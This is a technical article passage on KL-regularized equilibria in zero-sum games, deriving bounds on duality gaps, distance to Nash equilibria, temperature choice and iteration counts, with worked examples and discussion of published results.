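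The linear rate can also be limited to small τ, because the payoff differences that sustain a mixed policy must come from changes in the opponent's policy. In the game with Usual, Slip and Trap from the previous section, player 2's Nash policy plays Trap 3% of the time, but the reference gives Trap a probability of 10^−20. For player 2 to play Trap 3% of the time, Trap must be about 42.5τ better than Usual, and player 1 creates this difference by playing Left with probability 0.5 + 20.6τ. The linear estimate cannot hold above τ = 0.024, because this probability would exceed 1.

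The linear coefficient in this game is 41.3, so the gap is about 41.3τ when τ is small. This estimate matches the actual gap of 0.041 at τ = 0.001, but at τ = 0.01 it gives 0.41, and the actual gap is 0.331. At τ = 1 the gap is only 0.021. As τ decreases from 1, the gap first rises and then falls, returning to 0.021 only when τ is about 0.0005.

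## From a small gap to a distance from the Nash set

These rates describe how quickly the lost payoff shrinks, but a player can lose very little and still play far from every Nash policy. Suppose player 1 has two actions, the opponent has no influence, and one action is better by δ = 0.01. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.05, the softmax policy gives the better action only exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 times the probability of the worse one. Player 1 therefore chooses the worse action 45% of the time, while the only Nash policy never chooses it. Choosing the worse action loses only 0.01, so the duality gap is about 0.0045.

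In this game, choosing by coin toss has a gap of 0.005, and always playing the worse action has a gap of 0.01. Every possible policy would therefore meet a stopping threshold of 0.01. The probability of the worse action falls below 1% only at temperatures below about 0.0022, where the gap is below 0.0001.

If the payoff captures everything that matters, this is harmless, and there is little reason to lower τ further. It is a problem, and we need a bound on behaviour, if the worse action has consequences that the payoff leaves out or if someone wants to learn from the trained policy what good play looks like.

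### The conversion for matrix games

Let dist(x,y) be the Euclidean distance from a pair of policies to the nearest Nash pair, which is the square root of the summed squared differences in probability over both players' actions. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a constant c > 0 such that, for all pairs,

dist(x,y) ≤ Gap(x,y)/c.

This holds because the Nash equilibria are the solutions of a system of linear inequalities. A pair is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

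u(i,y) − u(x,j) ≤ 0 for every i and j,

and the largest amount by which a pair violates any of these inequalities is its duality gap. Alan Hoffman proved in 1952 that the distance from a point to the solutions of a linear system is at most a constant times the largest violation. The constant depends on the system's coefficients, which here are the payoffs.

The gap forms a surface over the space of policy pairs. The surface consists of finitely many flat pieces and is zero on the Nash set and positive elsewhere. At each pair outside the Nash set, the gap decreases at some maximum rate as the pair moves in the best direction. The largest valid c is the smallest of these maximum rates, and it is positive because there are only finitely many pieces.

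In the coin game, c is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The gap of 0.0453 at τ = 0.1 therefore means that the regularized equilibrium is within 0.064 of the Nash equilibrium. The true distance is 0.046. In the two-action example, c is only 0.01/√2, or about 0.0071, and the conversion gives 0.64, which is exactly the true distance.

Together, the conversion and the standard bound for uniform references imply that the regularized equilibrium lies within τ·(log m + log n)/c of the Nash set. In any fixed game, the distance therefore shrinks at least in proportion to τ, but c may be so small that the bound is useless at any practical temperature.

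The reverse conversion, from distance to gap, is much easier. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* that the gap is at most a constant times the distance. The constant depends only on the size of the payoffs and the number of actions, so a pair close to the Nash set always has a small gap.

### Where the constant appears in the literature

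Researchers mostly study c because it controls how fast algorithms converge. *First-order algorithm with O(ln(1/ε)) convergence for ε-equilibrium in two-person zero-sum games* (Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm, 2012) starts from a method by Nesterov that smooths the game and needs on the order of 1/ε steps to reach a gap of ε. It runs this method in rounds, each with a smaller target gap and less smoothing. The number of steps then grows only with log(1/ε), multiplied by the size of the payoff matrix and divided by a condition measure that plays the role of c. Later rounds need few steps because the previous round leaves a small gap, which the conversion turns into a small distance from the Nash set.

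Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010), in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*, write the condition measure as κ, the smallest number for which the distance is at most κ times the gap, so κ = 1/c. The original proof showed that κ is always finite but gave no explicit bound. Mordukhovich and colleagues derive an exact formula, which amounts to the smallest-rate description above. They do not expect it to be easy to compute, and remark that evaluating a condition measure can be as hard as solving the original problem, which here is finding a Nash equilibrium. This is a serious obstacle to using the conversion in practice.

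Wei and colleagues use a related condition called saddle-point metric subregularity. It requires the largest ratio of the two players' combined gain from a deviation to the length of that deviation to be at least a constant C times the distance to the Nash set. In a matrix game, no two pairs of policies are more than 2 apart, so the conversion above implies their condition with C = c/2. They prove that the condition holds for all matrix games, including those with many equilibria, and note that an earlier lemma of Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm gives a simpler proof. They then use it to show that, although plain gradient descent-ascent cycles, its optimistic variant approaches the Nash set at a geometric rate.

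Their proof also covers games where each player chooses from any polytope (a region with flat sides). It does not extend to curved regions, and Wei and colleagues construct a game with a curved boundary where the geometric rate fails. Near a curved boundary, the gap can grow with the square of the distance, so a gap of 0.0001 may correspond to a distance of order 0.01. The set of policies within K nats of a reference has a curved boundary, so when players have a fixed divergence budget, their distance from the Nash set may no longer be bounded in proportion to the gap.

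### Games with a tiny constant

In a three-item version of the coin game, player 1 again wins a prize whenever both players pick the same item. The prizes are 0.001, 0.002 and 1. At the Nash equilibrium, both players pick each item in inverse proportion to its prize, which gives probabilities of 66.6%, 33.3% and 0.07%.

Suppose player 1 always picks the third item and player 2 always picks the first. They never match, so player 2 cannot do better, and player 1 could gain only 0.001 by switching to the first item. The duality gap is 0.001, but the distance to the Nash equilibrium is about 1.33, so c is at most 0.00075. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, use this game, with smaller prizes of γ and 2γ, to prove that c can be arbitrarily close to zero even when each player has three actions. Rescaling the payoffs does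 not help, because it multiplies c and the payoff range by the same factor, so c remains tiny compared with the range.

The regularized equilibrium can also have a small duality gap and still be far from Nash play. With uniform references and τ = 0.01, player 1 picks the third item 31.7% of the time, almost 500 times as often as at the Nash equilibrium, yet the duality gap is only 0.00065. Player 2 almost never picks the third item, because a match there would mean a large loss, and player 1 gives up only the two tiny prizes by picking it.

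Anagnostides and Sandholm explain what makes c small in non-degenerate games, which have a unique equilibrium. They split the problem of finding the equilibrium into identifying the actions it uses and finding their probabilities. The first part is hard when an unused action is only slightly worse than the ones in use. The second is hard when the equilibrium plays some action very rarely, or when the payoffs of the actions in use are nearly linearly dependent, so that a small payoff error changes the solution a lot. Their lower bound on c is proportional to the smallest payoff margin of an unused action and to the square of the smallest probability of a used one. If that probability is one in a thousand, the bound includes a factor of one in a million. The true c may be much larger than this bound.

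They also show that extremely small values of c are fragile. Adding independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every payoff makes c, with high probability, at least some polynomial in s and 1/(mn). In the three-item game, noise of size 0.01 would be much larger than the two small prizes. However, the result applies to the noisy game, whose equilibrium may be far from that of the original. It also assumes independent noise, and Anagnostides and Sandholm leave dependent noise for future work. The bound can also be very small when a game has many actions.

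### How often a player can make a given mistake

We often want to know something narrower than the distance to an equilibrium, such as how frequently a player will choose some bad kind of action. That question has a simple answer that doesn't require c.

Let ȳ be a Nash policy for player 2, and let K be a set of player 1's actions that each earn at least δ less than the game's value v against ȳ. No action earns more than v against ȳ. If player 1's policy x gives K a total probability of x(K), then

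minⱼ u(x,j) ≤ u(x,ȳ) ≤ v − δ·x(K).

The exploitability of x is ε = v − minⱼ u(x,j), so

x(K) ≤ ε/δ.

A policy with an exploitability of 0.01 therefore spends at most 5% of its play on actions that lose at least 0.2. In the two-action example, the exploitability is 0.0045 and δ is 0.01, so the bound is 45%, which is exactly how often player 1 makes the mistake.

The margin δ must hold for every action in K. If K contains one action that loses 0.3 and another that loses 0.001, then δ is 0.001. Splitting K into groups with similar margins usually gives more information. The opponent's policy ȳ must also be a Nash policy of the original game, and both the margin and the exploitability must be computed without the KL penalty. If only the duality gap is known, it can replace ε because it is at least as large.

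A player's best-response gain cannot replace ε in this argument, because an action that loses to ȳ may be a best response to the opponent's current policy y. The gain does give a similar bound if every action in K earns at least δ less against y than a best response does. In that case, x(K) is at most player 1's gain divided by δ. This bound doesn't require a Nash policy, but it applies only to actions that are mistakes against y.

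Once ε reaches δ, the ratio is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous. No argument from ε and δ alone could give a better bound in this case. In the two-action example, a player who always chooses the worse action has an exploitability of exactly 0.01, which equals the margin.

This limits what a given temperature can guarantee. With 100 actions per player, uniform references and τ = 0.01, the sharp bound on the duality gap is 0.053. Actions that lose at least 0.2 then have a total probability of at most 26%, but the bound gives no guarantee for actions that lose 0.05. To limit actions that lose 0.1 to a total probability of 1%, ε must be at most 0.001, which the sharp bound guarantees only when τ is at most 0.00019.

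If the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure, the ε/δ bound also gives a value for c. Let K contain all of player 1's actions except the equilibrium one, define player 2's set the same way, and let δ be the smallest margin for either player. Adding the two bounds shows that c is at least δ/√2, which is its exact value in the two-action example. The argument is less useful for a mixed equilibrium, because every action that player 1's Nash policy uses earns exactly v against ȳ and so has zero margin. The bound can limit how often a player uses actions outside the Nash policy, but not how the player divides probability among the actions within it.

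### Games with many equilibria

When a game has several Nash equilibria, the conversion bounds the distance to the nearest one, but the gap does not identify which one is nearest. For example, if player 1 has two identical actions, two training runs can both reach a gap of zero, with player 1 always playing the first action in one run and always playing the second in the other.

Leal observed this in a matrix game where player 1 can give a safe action any probability from 0 to 1 without leaving the Nash set. With the solver's original step size, the median duality gap was 0.0007, but the probability of the safe action had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across random seeds. With a smaller step size, the seeds agreed to about three decimal places. In another game, Leal chose a reference to steer training to an equilibrium that plays a certain action 32% of the time. Training ended near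 18.6% instead, with a gap below 10^−8. This was also an equilibrium, so measuring the gap could not have shown that it was the wrong one.

The guarantee of Cen and colleagues does not require the equilibrium to be unique, which they list as an advantage over earlier results for a similar algorithm. It bounds the duality gap, so it does not determine which equilibrium the policies are near. As τ goes to 0, the exact regularized equilibrium approaches the Nash pair with the smallest divergence from the references, but an approximate solution with the same duality gap need not be close to that pair.

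The two players do not have to find the same equilibrium. Equilibria are interchangeable, so a pair of policies is close to the Nash set whenever each is close to some Nash policy for that player. A single policy with exploitability ε is within ε/c of that player's set of Nash policies, whatever the opponent does. The ε/δ argument works with any of the opponent's Nash policies, so one can use whichever gives the largest margin. But an action that appears in any of player 1's Nash policies has zero margin against every Nash policy of the opponent, so the argument can exclude only actions that none of player 1's Nash policies use.

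Having many equilibria is also closely related to having a tiny c. In the two-action example, c is δ/√2, which goes to zero as the actions become equally good. The distance jumps near δ = 0 because the Nash set changes abruptly there. Every mix is a Nash policy at δ = 0, so the distance is zero, but at δ = 10^−6 a coin toss is 0.71 away from the only Nash policy, although it loses almost nothing.

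Such jumps are a problem when the payoffs are estimates. In *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020) study players who estimate a game from samples and then solve the estimated game. For their result on policies, they assume a solver whose policies change only slightly when the game's value changes slightly.

The KL penalty provides similar stability. If no payoff changes by more than e and the references stay fixed, the absolute changes in both players' equilibrium probabilities add up to at most 2e/τ. This follows from the same comparison of best replies that limited the players' distance from their references. In the two-action example at τ = 0.05, swapping the two payoffs moves the Nash policy from always playing one action to always playing the other, while the regularized policy's probability of playing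 the originally better action only falls from 55% to 45%. When payoffs are known only to within 0.01, that near-even split may describe good play better than either Nash policy.

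## How the bounds grow in games with many moves

The bounds so far apply to games in which each player chooses once. In a longer game, a player can depart from the reference policy at every move, and the natural regularizer penalizes each departure. How far the equilibrium can lie from Nash play then depends on how these penalties add up.

In a sequential game, a policy x assigns a probability distribution x(·|s) to each position s where player 1 moves, and the reference ρ does the same. Player 1's total charge C₁(x,y) is the expected sum of KL(x(·|s)‖ρ(·|s)) over the positions where player 1 moves when x plays against y. With C₂(x,y) as the corresponding sum for player 2, the regularized objective is

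f(x,y) = u(x,y) − τ·C₁(x,y) + τ·C₂(x,y).

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* uses this penalty in games with a fixed number of steps, where both players see the current position and move at the same time. Its algorithm finds the equilibrium by backward induction. It first solves a one-shot regularized game at each position in the last step. It then includes the regularized values of those games in the payoffs one step earlier, and repeats the process back to the first step.

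### The per-move bound

Take any pair of policies (x,y). Let z be player 1's best response to y and w player 2's best response to x, both in the original game. The duality gap is u(z,y) − u(x,w). Using the definition of f to replace each payoff gives

Gap(x,y) = f(z,y) − f(x,w) + τ·( C₁(z,y) + C₂(x,w) − C₂(z,y) − C₁(x,w) ).

The difference f(z,y) − f(x,w) is at most the regularized gap, which is zero at the regularized equilibrium. The two subtracted terms are cross terms. C₂(z,y) is what player 2's current policy pays in the positions that player 1's best response leads to, and C₁(x,w) is the reverse. KL divergences are never negative, so dropping the cross terms can only raise the right-hand side. At the regularized equilibrium, therefore,

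Gap(x,y) ≤ τ·( C₁(z,y) + C₂(x,w) ).

The Nash gap is at most τ times the sum of the KL divergences that the two best responses would accumulate, each along its own play. For an approximate equilibrium, the bound increases by the gap in the regularized game.

A player always has a best response that picks a single action at each position. If that action has reference probability r, the move costs log(1/r) nats. With V choices at every move, T moves per player and a uniform reference, each best response pays T·log V, and

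Gap(x,y) ≤ 2τT·log V.

For V = 10, T = 20 and τ = 0.001, each best response contributes 46.05 nats and the bound is 0.092. This bound is still informative if the final payoff lies between 0 and 1, but at the same temperature it becomes vacuous once each player has about 217 moves.

The bound does not depend on the total number of positions in the game, because the players incur a KL penalty only at the positions they reach. The example allows 10^40 plays, but each passes through only 40 positions.

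With a reference that is not uniform, the total depends on how unlikely the best response's moves are under the reference, and forced moves add nothing. Suppose the reference gives the best action a probability of 0.9 at 19 of the moves and one in a million at the other. The rare move then contributes 13.8 nats and the 19 likely moves contribute 2.0 nats together. The total of 15.8 nats is about a third of the 46 nats under a uniform reference.

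### What the cross terms do

In a one-shot game, player 1 cannot affect the size of player 2's penalty, so the cross terms are KL(y‖σ) and KL(x‖ρ), the two terms subtracted in the earlier bound. In a sequential game, player 1 can steer play towards positions where player 2's penalty is large, and has a reason to do so because the penalized game adds that penalty to player 1's payoff to remain zero-sum.

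For example, suppose player 1 chooses Left or Right. Right ends the game and gives player 1 a payoff of 0.05. After Left, player 2 chooses among 1,000 actions, one of which gives player 1 a payoff of 0, while each of the others gives player 1 a payoff of 1. Both references are uniform and τ = 0.01.

Player 2 nearly always picks the free action, so Left earns player 1 almost nothing in the original game. But picking that action consistently has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.91 nats, which gives player 2 a penalty of 0.069. The penalized game adds this amount to player 1's payoff, which makes Left look better than Right. Player 1 therefore goes Left 87% of the time and gives up 0.0435 on average.

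That loss is more than six times τ·log 2 = 0.0069, although player 1 has only one decision with two options. In a one-shot game, player 1 could gain at most τ·log 2 by deviating, but in a sequential game the corresponding limit applies only to the sum of the two players' gains. If each player's penalty were subtracted from their own payoff without being added to the other's, player 1's gain would again be at most 0.0069, but the penalized game would no longer be zero-sum and the earlier proof of a unique equilibrium would not apply.

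The bound on the whole gap is 0.067 here. Keeping the cross terms lowers it to 0.064, still well above the true gap of 0.0435. The cross terms can matter much more when both equilibrium policies are far from their references, but computing them requires solving the game first.

### Penalties on whole sequences

Some methods penalize a player's whole sequence of moves at once. The chain rule for KL divergence shows that this is the same penalty. The probability of a complete play is a product of player 1's action probabilities, player 2's action probabilities and the probabilities of any chance events. If ρ replaces x while player 2 continues to use y, only player 1's factors change. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is therefore

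Σₜ log( x(aₜ|sₜ)/ρ(aₜ|sₜ) ),

where aₜ is player 1's action at their t-th move and sₜ is the position. Averaged over plays of x against y, the left side is the KL divergence between two distributions over complete plays, and each term of the sum becomes the KL divergence at one move. The total is exactly C₁(x,y). So a penalty of τ on the sequence and a penalty of τ on every move have the same equilibrium and the same bound.

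The duality gap itself can grow with T. Suppose each player types a 20-digit code, neither player's code affects the other's payoff, and one code is worth slightly more than the rest. Each player makes 20 choices, but the game is equivalent to a one-shot game in which the best action has a reference probability of 10^−20. With the right advantage for the best code, each player's gain from switching to it reaches the sharp one-shot bound for that probability, 41.3τ. At τ = 0.001 the duality gap is then 0.083, about a tenth below the per-move bound of 0.092.

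Averaging the penalty over moves instead of summing it changes the game, because a weight of τ on the average over T moves equals a weight of τ/T on the sum. In the example with V = 10 and T = 20, a weight of 0.001 on the average corresponds to τ = 0.00005, and the bound falls from 0.092 to 0.0046. Matching the original penalty would take a weight of 0.02 on the average. If one experiment sums the penalty and another averages it, both can report a temperature of 0.001 while their actual penalty weights differ by a factor of T.

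If plays vary in length and the penalty is an average over each play's own moves, no single τ describes it, because each move in a 40-move play has half the weight of a move in a 20-move play. A player whose KL divergence from the reference totals 46 nats over 20 moves could halve the average by adding 20 moves that follow the reference exactly. The chain rule therefore no longer makes the penalty a fixed multiple of the sequence's KL divergence.

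The KL penalty and the entropy bonus also differ when plays vary in length. In a one-shot game with a uniform reference, the two are equivalent because their effects on the payoff differ only by the logarithm of the number of choices, which is constant. In a sequential game, the sum of these logarithms along a play is constant only if every play offers the same numbers of choices. Otherwise, the entropy bonus gives a player an extra reason to seek longer plays and positions with more options, while the KL penalty does not.

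### Discounted games

Many papers study games that never end. At each step of a discounted Markov game, both players see the current state and choose actions, player 1 receives a reward, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and both actions. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The same discount applies to the penalties.

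The derivation of the per-move bound works as before, with each move's KL divergence multiplied by γ^t. With uniform references and m and n actions per state, a best response pays at most log m or log n at each step. The weights add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ),

so the bound at the regularized equilibrium is

Gap(x,y) ≤ τ·(log m + log n)/(1−γ).

Discounting by γ gives the same expected totals as ending the game with probability 1−γ after each step. The game then lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, and this number replaces T in the bounds.

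Cen and colleagues prove a closely related inequality for Markov games. For any pair of policies, the regularized and original values differ by at most τ·(log m + log n)/(1−γ). To reach a duality gap of ε, they set τ to order (1−γ)ε/log m, where m is the larger number of actions, but they don't give the constant. By the bound above, τ = (1−γ)ε/(log m + log n) is low enough for an exact regularized equilibrium.

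The lower temperature also makes the regularized game slower to solve. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/(τ(1−γ)²) iterations, up to logarithmic factors. With their choice of τ, this becomes 1/((1−γ)³ε), so one of the three factors of 1/(1−γ) comes from the temperature.

Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, lower τ as training proceeds, so they need to compare values at two temperatures. Write J_τ(x,y) for the regularized value of a pair of policies, averaged over the starting state. Their Lemma 3 includes the inequality

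−(τ−τ′)·log n/(1−γ) ≤ J_τ(x,y) − J_τ′(x,y) ≤ (τ−τ′)·log m/(1−γ)

for every pair of policies and all τ ≥ τ′ ≥ 0. The proof writes the difference as (τ−τ′) times the discounted sum of player 1's entropies minus player 2's, and bounds each sum separately.

The lemma compares values and does not mention the duality gap, but a bound on the gap follows quickly. Setting τ′ = 0 and applying the inequality to (z,y) and (x,w) gives

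Gap(x,y) ≤ regularized gap + τ·(log m + log n)/(1−γ).

The symmetric inequality of Cen and colleagues would again double the second term.

The other two parts of the lemma compare the values of the regularized equilibria at τ and τ′, and the values that a fixed policy for player 1 guarantees at the two temperatures. In the preprint, both parts limit the difference to (τ−τ′)·log m above and (τ−τ′)·log n below, without the factor 1/(1−γ). These limits cannot hold in general, because the proof bounds a whole discounted sum of entropies by the largest entropy at a single step. Suppose all rewards are zero, player 1 has two actions and player 2 has one. At temperature τ, player 1 chooses each action with probability 1/2 and collects an entropy bonus of 0.69τ at every step. With γ = 0.99 the discounted total is 69τ, but the lemma allows the value to differ from the value at temperature zero by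 at most 0.69τ.

Zeng and colleagues use these two parts to derive convergence to a Nash equilibrium of the original game from convergence in the regularized game. Restoring the missing factor increases the constants in their final bound, but the error after k updates still seems to be of order k^(−1/3).

### Rewards at every step and payoffs at the end

Whether a longer game needs a lower temperature depends on how the payoffs grow. Both papers on discounted games assume rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, so the total payoff can be as large as 1/(1−γ). Dividing the bound by this range leaves τ·(log m + log n), which does not depend on the discount factor.

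Cen and colleagues run one of their simulations with 20 actions per player and γ = 0.99. In a game of that size, τ = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.60 on totals that can range from 0 to 100. A temperature of about 0.0017 guarantees a tolerance of 1% of the range (ε = 1) at the exact regularized equilibrium. The same temperature also guarantees 1% of the range at γ = 0.9 or γ = 0.999.

If a game's only payoff comes at the end, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the payoff range stays at 1 however many moves the game has, but the bound grows in proportion to T. Keeping the same guarantee therefore requires τ to shrink as 1/T. A temperature that works well in a 20-step game with a reward at each step may be 20 times too high for a 20-step game with a reward only at the end.

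### Hidden information and contingency plans

In poker, a player does not see the opponent's cards. All positions that look the same to a player form an information set, and the player must use the same action probabilities at every position in it. The best responses z and w must follow this rule too. The per-move bound still holds because its derivation compares whole policies and does not depend on what the players can see. Backward induction no longer works in the simple form above, because the best action depends on how likely each position in the information set is, which depends on earlier play.

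Another way to handle hidden information is to turn the game into a one-shot game in which each action is a complete plan for what the player will do at every information set. The one-shot bound applied to these plans is much larger than the per-move bound. Suppose player 1 receives one of 1,000 equally likely cards and then bets or checks. There are 2^1000 plans, and the logarithm of that number is 693. But during the game player 1 holds one card and chooses once between two actions, so the per-move penalty is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats.

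In longer games the difference is enormous. Suppose player 1 moves 20 times, with 10 choices each time, and after every move sees which of 10 replies the opponent makes. A plan must specify a choice for the first move, for each of the 10 situations player 1 could face at the second move, and so on up to the 10^19 possible situations at the last move. The natural logarithm of the number of plans is about 2.6 × 10^19, compared with 46 for the 20 choices made in a single play.

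Penalizing divergence over plans can also cause a larger error. In the card game, each card arrives only once in 1,000 games on average, so its payoff is weighted by 1/1,000, but the KL divergence of the plan's choice for that card counts in full. The player therefore behaves as if the temperature were 1,000τ. If betting is worth 0.5 more than checking with every card, then at τ = 0.001 the player checks 38% of the time and loses an average of 0.19 compared with always betting. If the penalty applied only to the choice for the card actually held, the player would practically never check.

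Dilated entropy is a family of regularizers that makes these differences explicit. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2021), in *Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces*, describe it for games in which the players never forget what they have seen or done. In KL form with uniform references, player 1's regularizer is

Σⱼ αⱼ·x(j)·KL(xⱼ‖uniform).

The sum runs over player 1's information sets j, and xⱼ is player 1's distribution over actions at j. The factor x(j) is the product of player 1's own action probabilities on the way to j, excluding the probabilities of the opponent's moves and chance events. The designer chooses the fixed weights αⱼ.

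If every weight is 1, this regularizer equals the divergence over contingency plans when the plan's choices at different information sets are independent. It would equal the penalty along the play only if αⱼ were the probability qⱼ that the opponent's moves and chance allow the game to reach j. That probability changes with the opponent's policy, so fixed weights can't reproduce it in general. With fixed weights, each player's regularizer depends only on that player's policy, and the cross terms reduce to constants for each policy, as in a one-shot game. However, the effective temperature at j becomes ταⱼ/qⱼ, which is very high at information sets that rarely arise.

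Farina and colleagues choose the weights to make equilibrium-finding algorithms fast. These algorithms need a regularizer with enough curvature, and their guaranteed error after a given number of iterations grows with the regularizer's largest value. In an earlier scheme, the weights double at each level of the decision tree, so the weight at the first decision grows at least as fast as 2^D, where D is the tree's depth. With the new weights, the weight at any information set is at most the number of decisions at or below it. The curvature guarantee stays the same, and the guaranteed convergence rate improves by a factor of 2^(D+2). Farina and colleagues also report faster convergence in their experiments.

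The exponential factor matters most when the tree is long and thin. If each of 20 decisions leads to just one further decision, the earlier weight at the first decision is 2,097,150 and the new one is 20. In a bushy tree the number of decisions is itself exponential in the depth, so even the new weights can be huge. The table shows the largest possible value of each regularizer, in nats, for a player with 20 moves and 10 choices per move:

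| Regularizer | Player sees no replies | Player sees one of 10 replies after each move |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of KL along the play | 46 | 46 |
| Dilated entropy, all weights 1 | 46 | 2.6 × 10^19 |
| Dilated entropy, new weights | 484 | 5.1 × 10^20 |
| Dilated entropy, earlier weights | 9.7 million | 5.1 × 10^25 |

At a fixed temperature τ, that player's contribution to the bound on the duality gap is τ times these numbers. Even when the player sees no replies, the contribution is about ten times as large with the new weights as with the sum along the play. The algorithms that Farina and colleagues study approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game rather than keeping a fixed penalty, so a larger regularizer slows them down but leaves no permanent error.

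## Choosing the strength, and what training guarantees certify

A lower temperature brings the regularized equilibrium closer to Nash play but makes it harder to find. Training also stops before it reaches that equilibrium exactly, which adds a second error. Let (x,y) be a pair with regularized gap δ, b player 1's best response to y in the original game, and c player 2's best response to x. The earlier argument for approximate equilibria then gives

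Gap(x,y) ≤ δ + τ·L, where L = log(1/ρ(b)) + log(1/σ(c)).

With uniform references, L is log m + log n.

In a matrix game, anyone who can compute δ exactly can also compute the original gap, because both calculations use the expected payoff of every action against the current opponent. The inequality is therefore more useful for choosing τ before training and for working out what a theorem about δ implies for the original game.

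### Iterations needed at a fixed temperature

Cen and colleagues prove how quickly δ shrinks for an algorithm they call the predictive update. In each iteration, player 1 replaces its policy x with

x_new(i) ∝ x(i)^(1−ητ)·exp(η·u(i,y′)),

where η is the step size and y′ is a prediction of player 2's next policy. The exponent 1 − ητ pulls the policy towards uniform, and the exponential factor pulls it towards actions that do well against y′. To get the prediction, the algorithm first makes a trial update of both players against each other's current policies. Then it goes back and makes the real update against the trial policies.

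If the players could see each other's next policies, their divergence from the regularized equilibrium would be multiplied by 1 − ητ at every step. With η = 1/τ, they would reach it in one step. In practice they must predict those policies, and the predictions are accurate enough only when the steps are small, so the theorem requires η ≤ 1/(τ + 2R), where R is the largest absolute payoff. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the largest allowed η reduces the divergence by a third per step at τ = 1, but by only 0.05% per step at τ = 0.001.

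Starting from uniform policies, the regularized gap after t iterations is at most

(1/η + 2R²/τ)·(1 − ητ)^(t−1)·(log m + log n).

This is linear convergence, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. A lower temperature τ slows the shrinking and also raises the starting constant in the bound, but the constant matters much less because the number of iterations depends on it only through its logarithm.

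To guarantee a gap of ε in the original game, Cen and colleagues make τ proportional to ε. The number of iterations, roughly R/τ times a logarithm, then becomes roughly R/ε times logarithmic factors. This is much slower than the linear convergence at fixed τ, because a smaller ε requires a lower temperature.

How one divides ε between the two errors also matters. With 100 actions per player, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives these iteration counts:

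| Choice of temperature | τ | Target for δ | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of Cen and colleagues | 0.0027 | 0.05 | 8,700 |
| Half of ε for the penalty | 0.0054 | 0.05 | 4,100 |
| Nine-tenths of ε for the penalty | 0.0098 | 0.01 | 2,500 |

It is best to allocate almost all of the tolerance to the penalty. Making δ five times smaller adds only a few hundred iterations at a given temperature, whereas halving τ about doubles the count. With the last choice, reducing ε to 0.01 multiplies the count by 14, to about 34,000 iterations.

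Cen and colleagues also allow the players to have different temperatures. The larger temperature limits the step size and the smaller one sets the convergence rate, so lowering one player's temperature slows the guaranteed convergence of both.

These guarantees require both players to follow the algorithm. For the case where the opponent may do anything, Cen and colleagues use a variant with decreasing step sizes and bound the player's regret, which is how much more the player loses than the best fixed policy would have lost against the same sequence of opponent policies. One part of the bound scales with 1/τ and another with τ, so the best temperature for T rounds is of order √(log T/T). This guarantee takes many more rounds than convergence in self-play. With 100 actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the best temperature for a million rounds is about 0.006, and the bound on the average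 regret is still 0.12.

### What the offline-learning guarantees bound

In offline learning, the players must estimate the payoffs from a fixed set of n records. Zhang and colleagues fit a payoff function to the records by least squares and then solve the regularized game with the estimated payoffs. They prove that the regularized gap shrinks at a rate of about 1/n. An earlier method for the same kind of game, which deliberately underestimates uncertain payoffs, guaranteed a rate of only about 1/√n.

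A simpler case shows where the faster rate comes from. Suppose every estimated payoff is within e of the true one. Estimation errors then change the exponents in each player's softmax by at most e/τ. Zhang and colleagues use a standard lemma that the KL divergence between two softmax policies is at most half the square of the largest change in the exponents, or e²/(2τ²) here. The regularized gap is τ times the sum of the two players' divergences from their penalized best replies, so it is at most

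τ·( e²/(2τ²) + e²/(2τ²) ) = e²/τ.

Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√n, and squaring them gives 1/n.

This fast rate does not carry over to the original gap. In the simple case, the original gap is at most e²/τ + τL. Setting τ = e/√L minimizes this bound at 2e√L, which shrinks only as 1/√n. Solving the estimated game without a penalty gives a gap of at most 2e, because each best-response value is off by at most e. This argument therefore shows no advantage from the penalty for the original gap. With 100 actions per player, uniform references and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.061 with the best τ and 0.02 without a penalty.

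If τ stays fixed, more data hardly lowers the bound on the original gap. At τ = 0.1, a hundred times as many records would lower the bound on the regularized gap from 0.001 to 0.00001, but the bound on the original gap would fall only from 0.922 to 0.921.

A small example shows that the original gap can be that large. Suppose each player has one good action with a reference probability of 1/1,000. A player who uses it wins 1 from an opponent who does not, and otherwise they draw. At τ = 0.2, the payoff advantage multiplies the odds of the good action by exp(5), or about 148, which raises its probability to 12.9%. These strategies are the exact regularized equilibrium, so their regularized gap is zero. But each player could gain 0.871 by always using the good action, so the original duality gap is 1.74 out of a possible 2. The Nash equilibrium, where both players always use the good action,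 has a regularized gap of 0.82. The two measures therefore rank these strategy pairs in opposite orders, and training that minimizes the regularized gap would move the players away from Nash play.

Zhang and colleagues require the records to be informative about the regularized equilibrium and about all pairs of policies in which one player deviates from it. This condition, called unilateral coverage, does not require accurate estimates for every pair of actions. The theorem's coverage constant measures how much estimation errors in the records can grow for those pairs of policies. The regularized equilibrium changes with τ, so this constant can change too, and records that are adequate at one temperature may be inadequate at a lower one.

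Weakening the penalty also loosens another step in their proof, which bounds part of the gap by 1/(2τ) times the expected squared distance between a player's learned policy and its equilibrium policy. For a given payoff error, that distance can itself grow as 1/τ, so a bound that uses this step can grow faster than the e²/τ of the simple case.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* proves the 1/n rate for games with several steps, again under unilateral coverage. The paper describes its duality gap as a measure of how exploitable a policy is by optimal adversaries, but the KL penalty also applies to these adversaries. It compares its rate with four earlier results of about 1/√n. Three of these are for games without a penalty and use the original duality gap, so the comparison does not show that the new method finds Nash play with less data.

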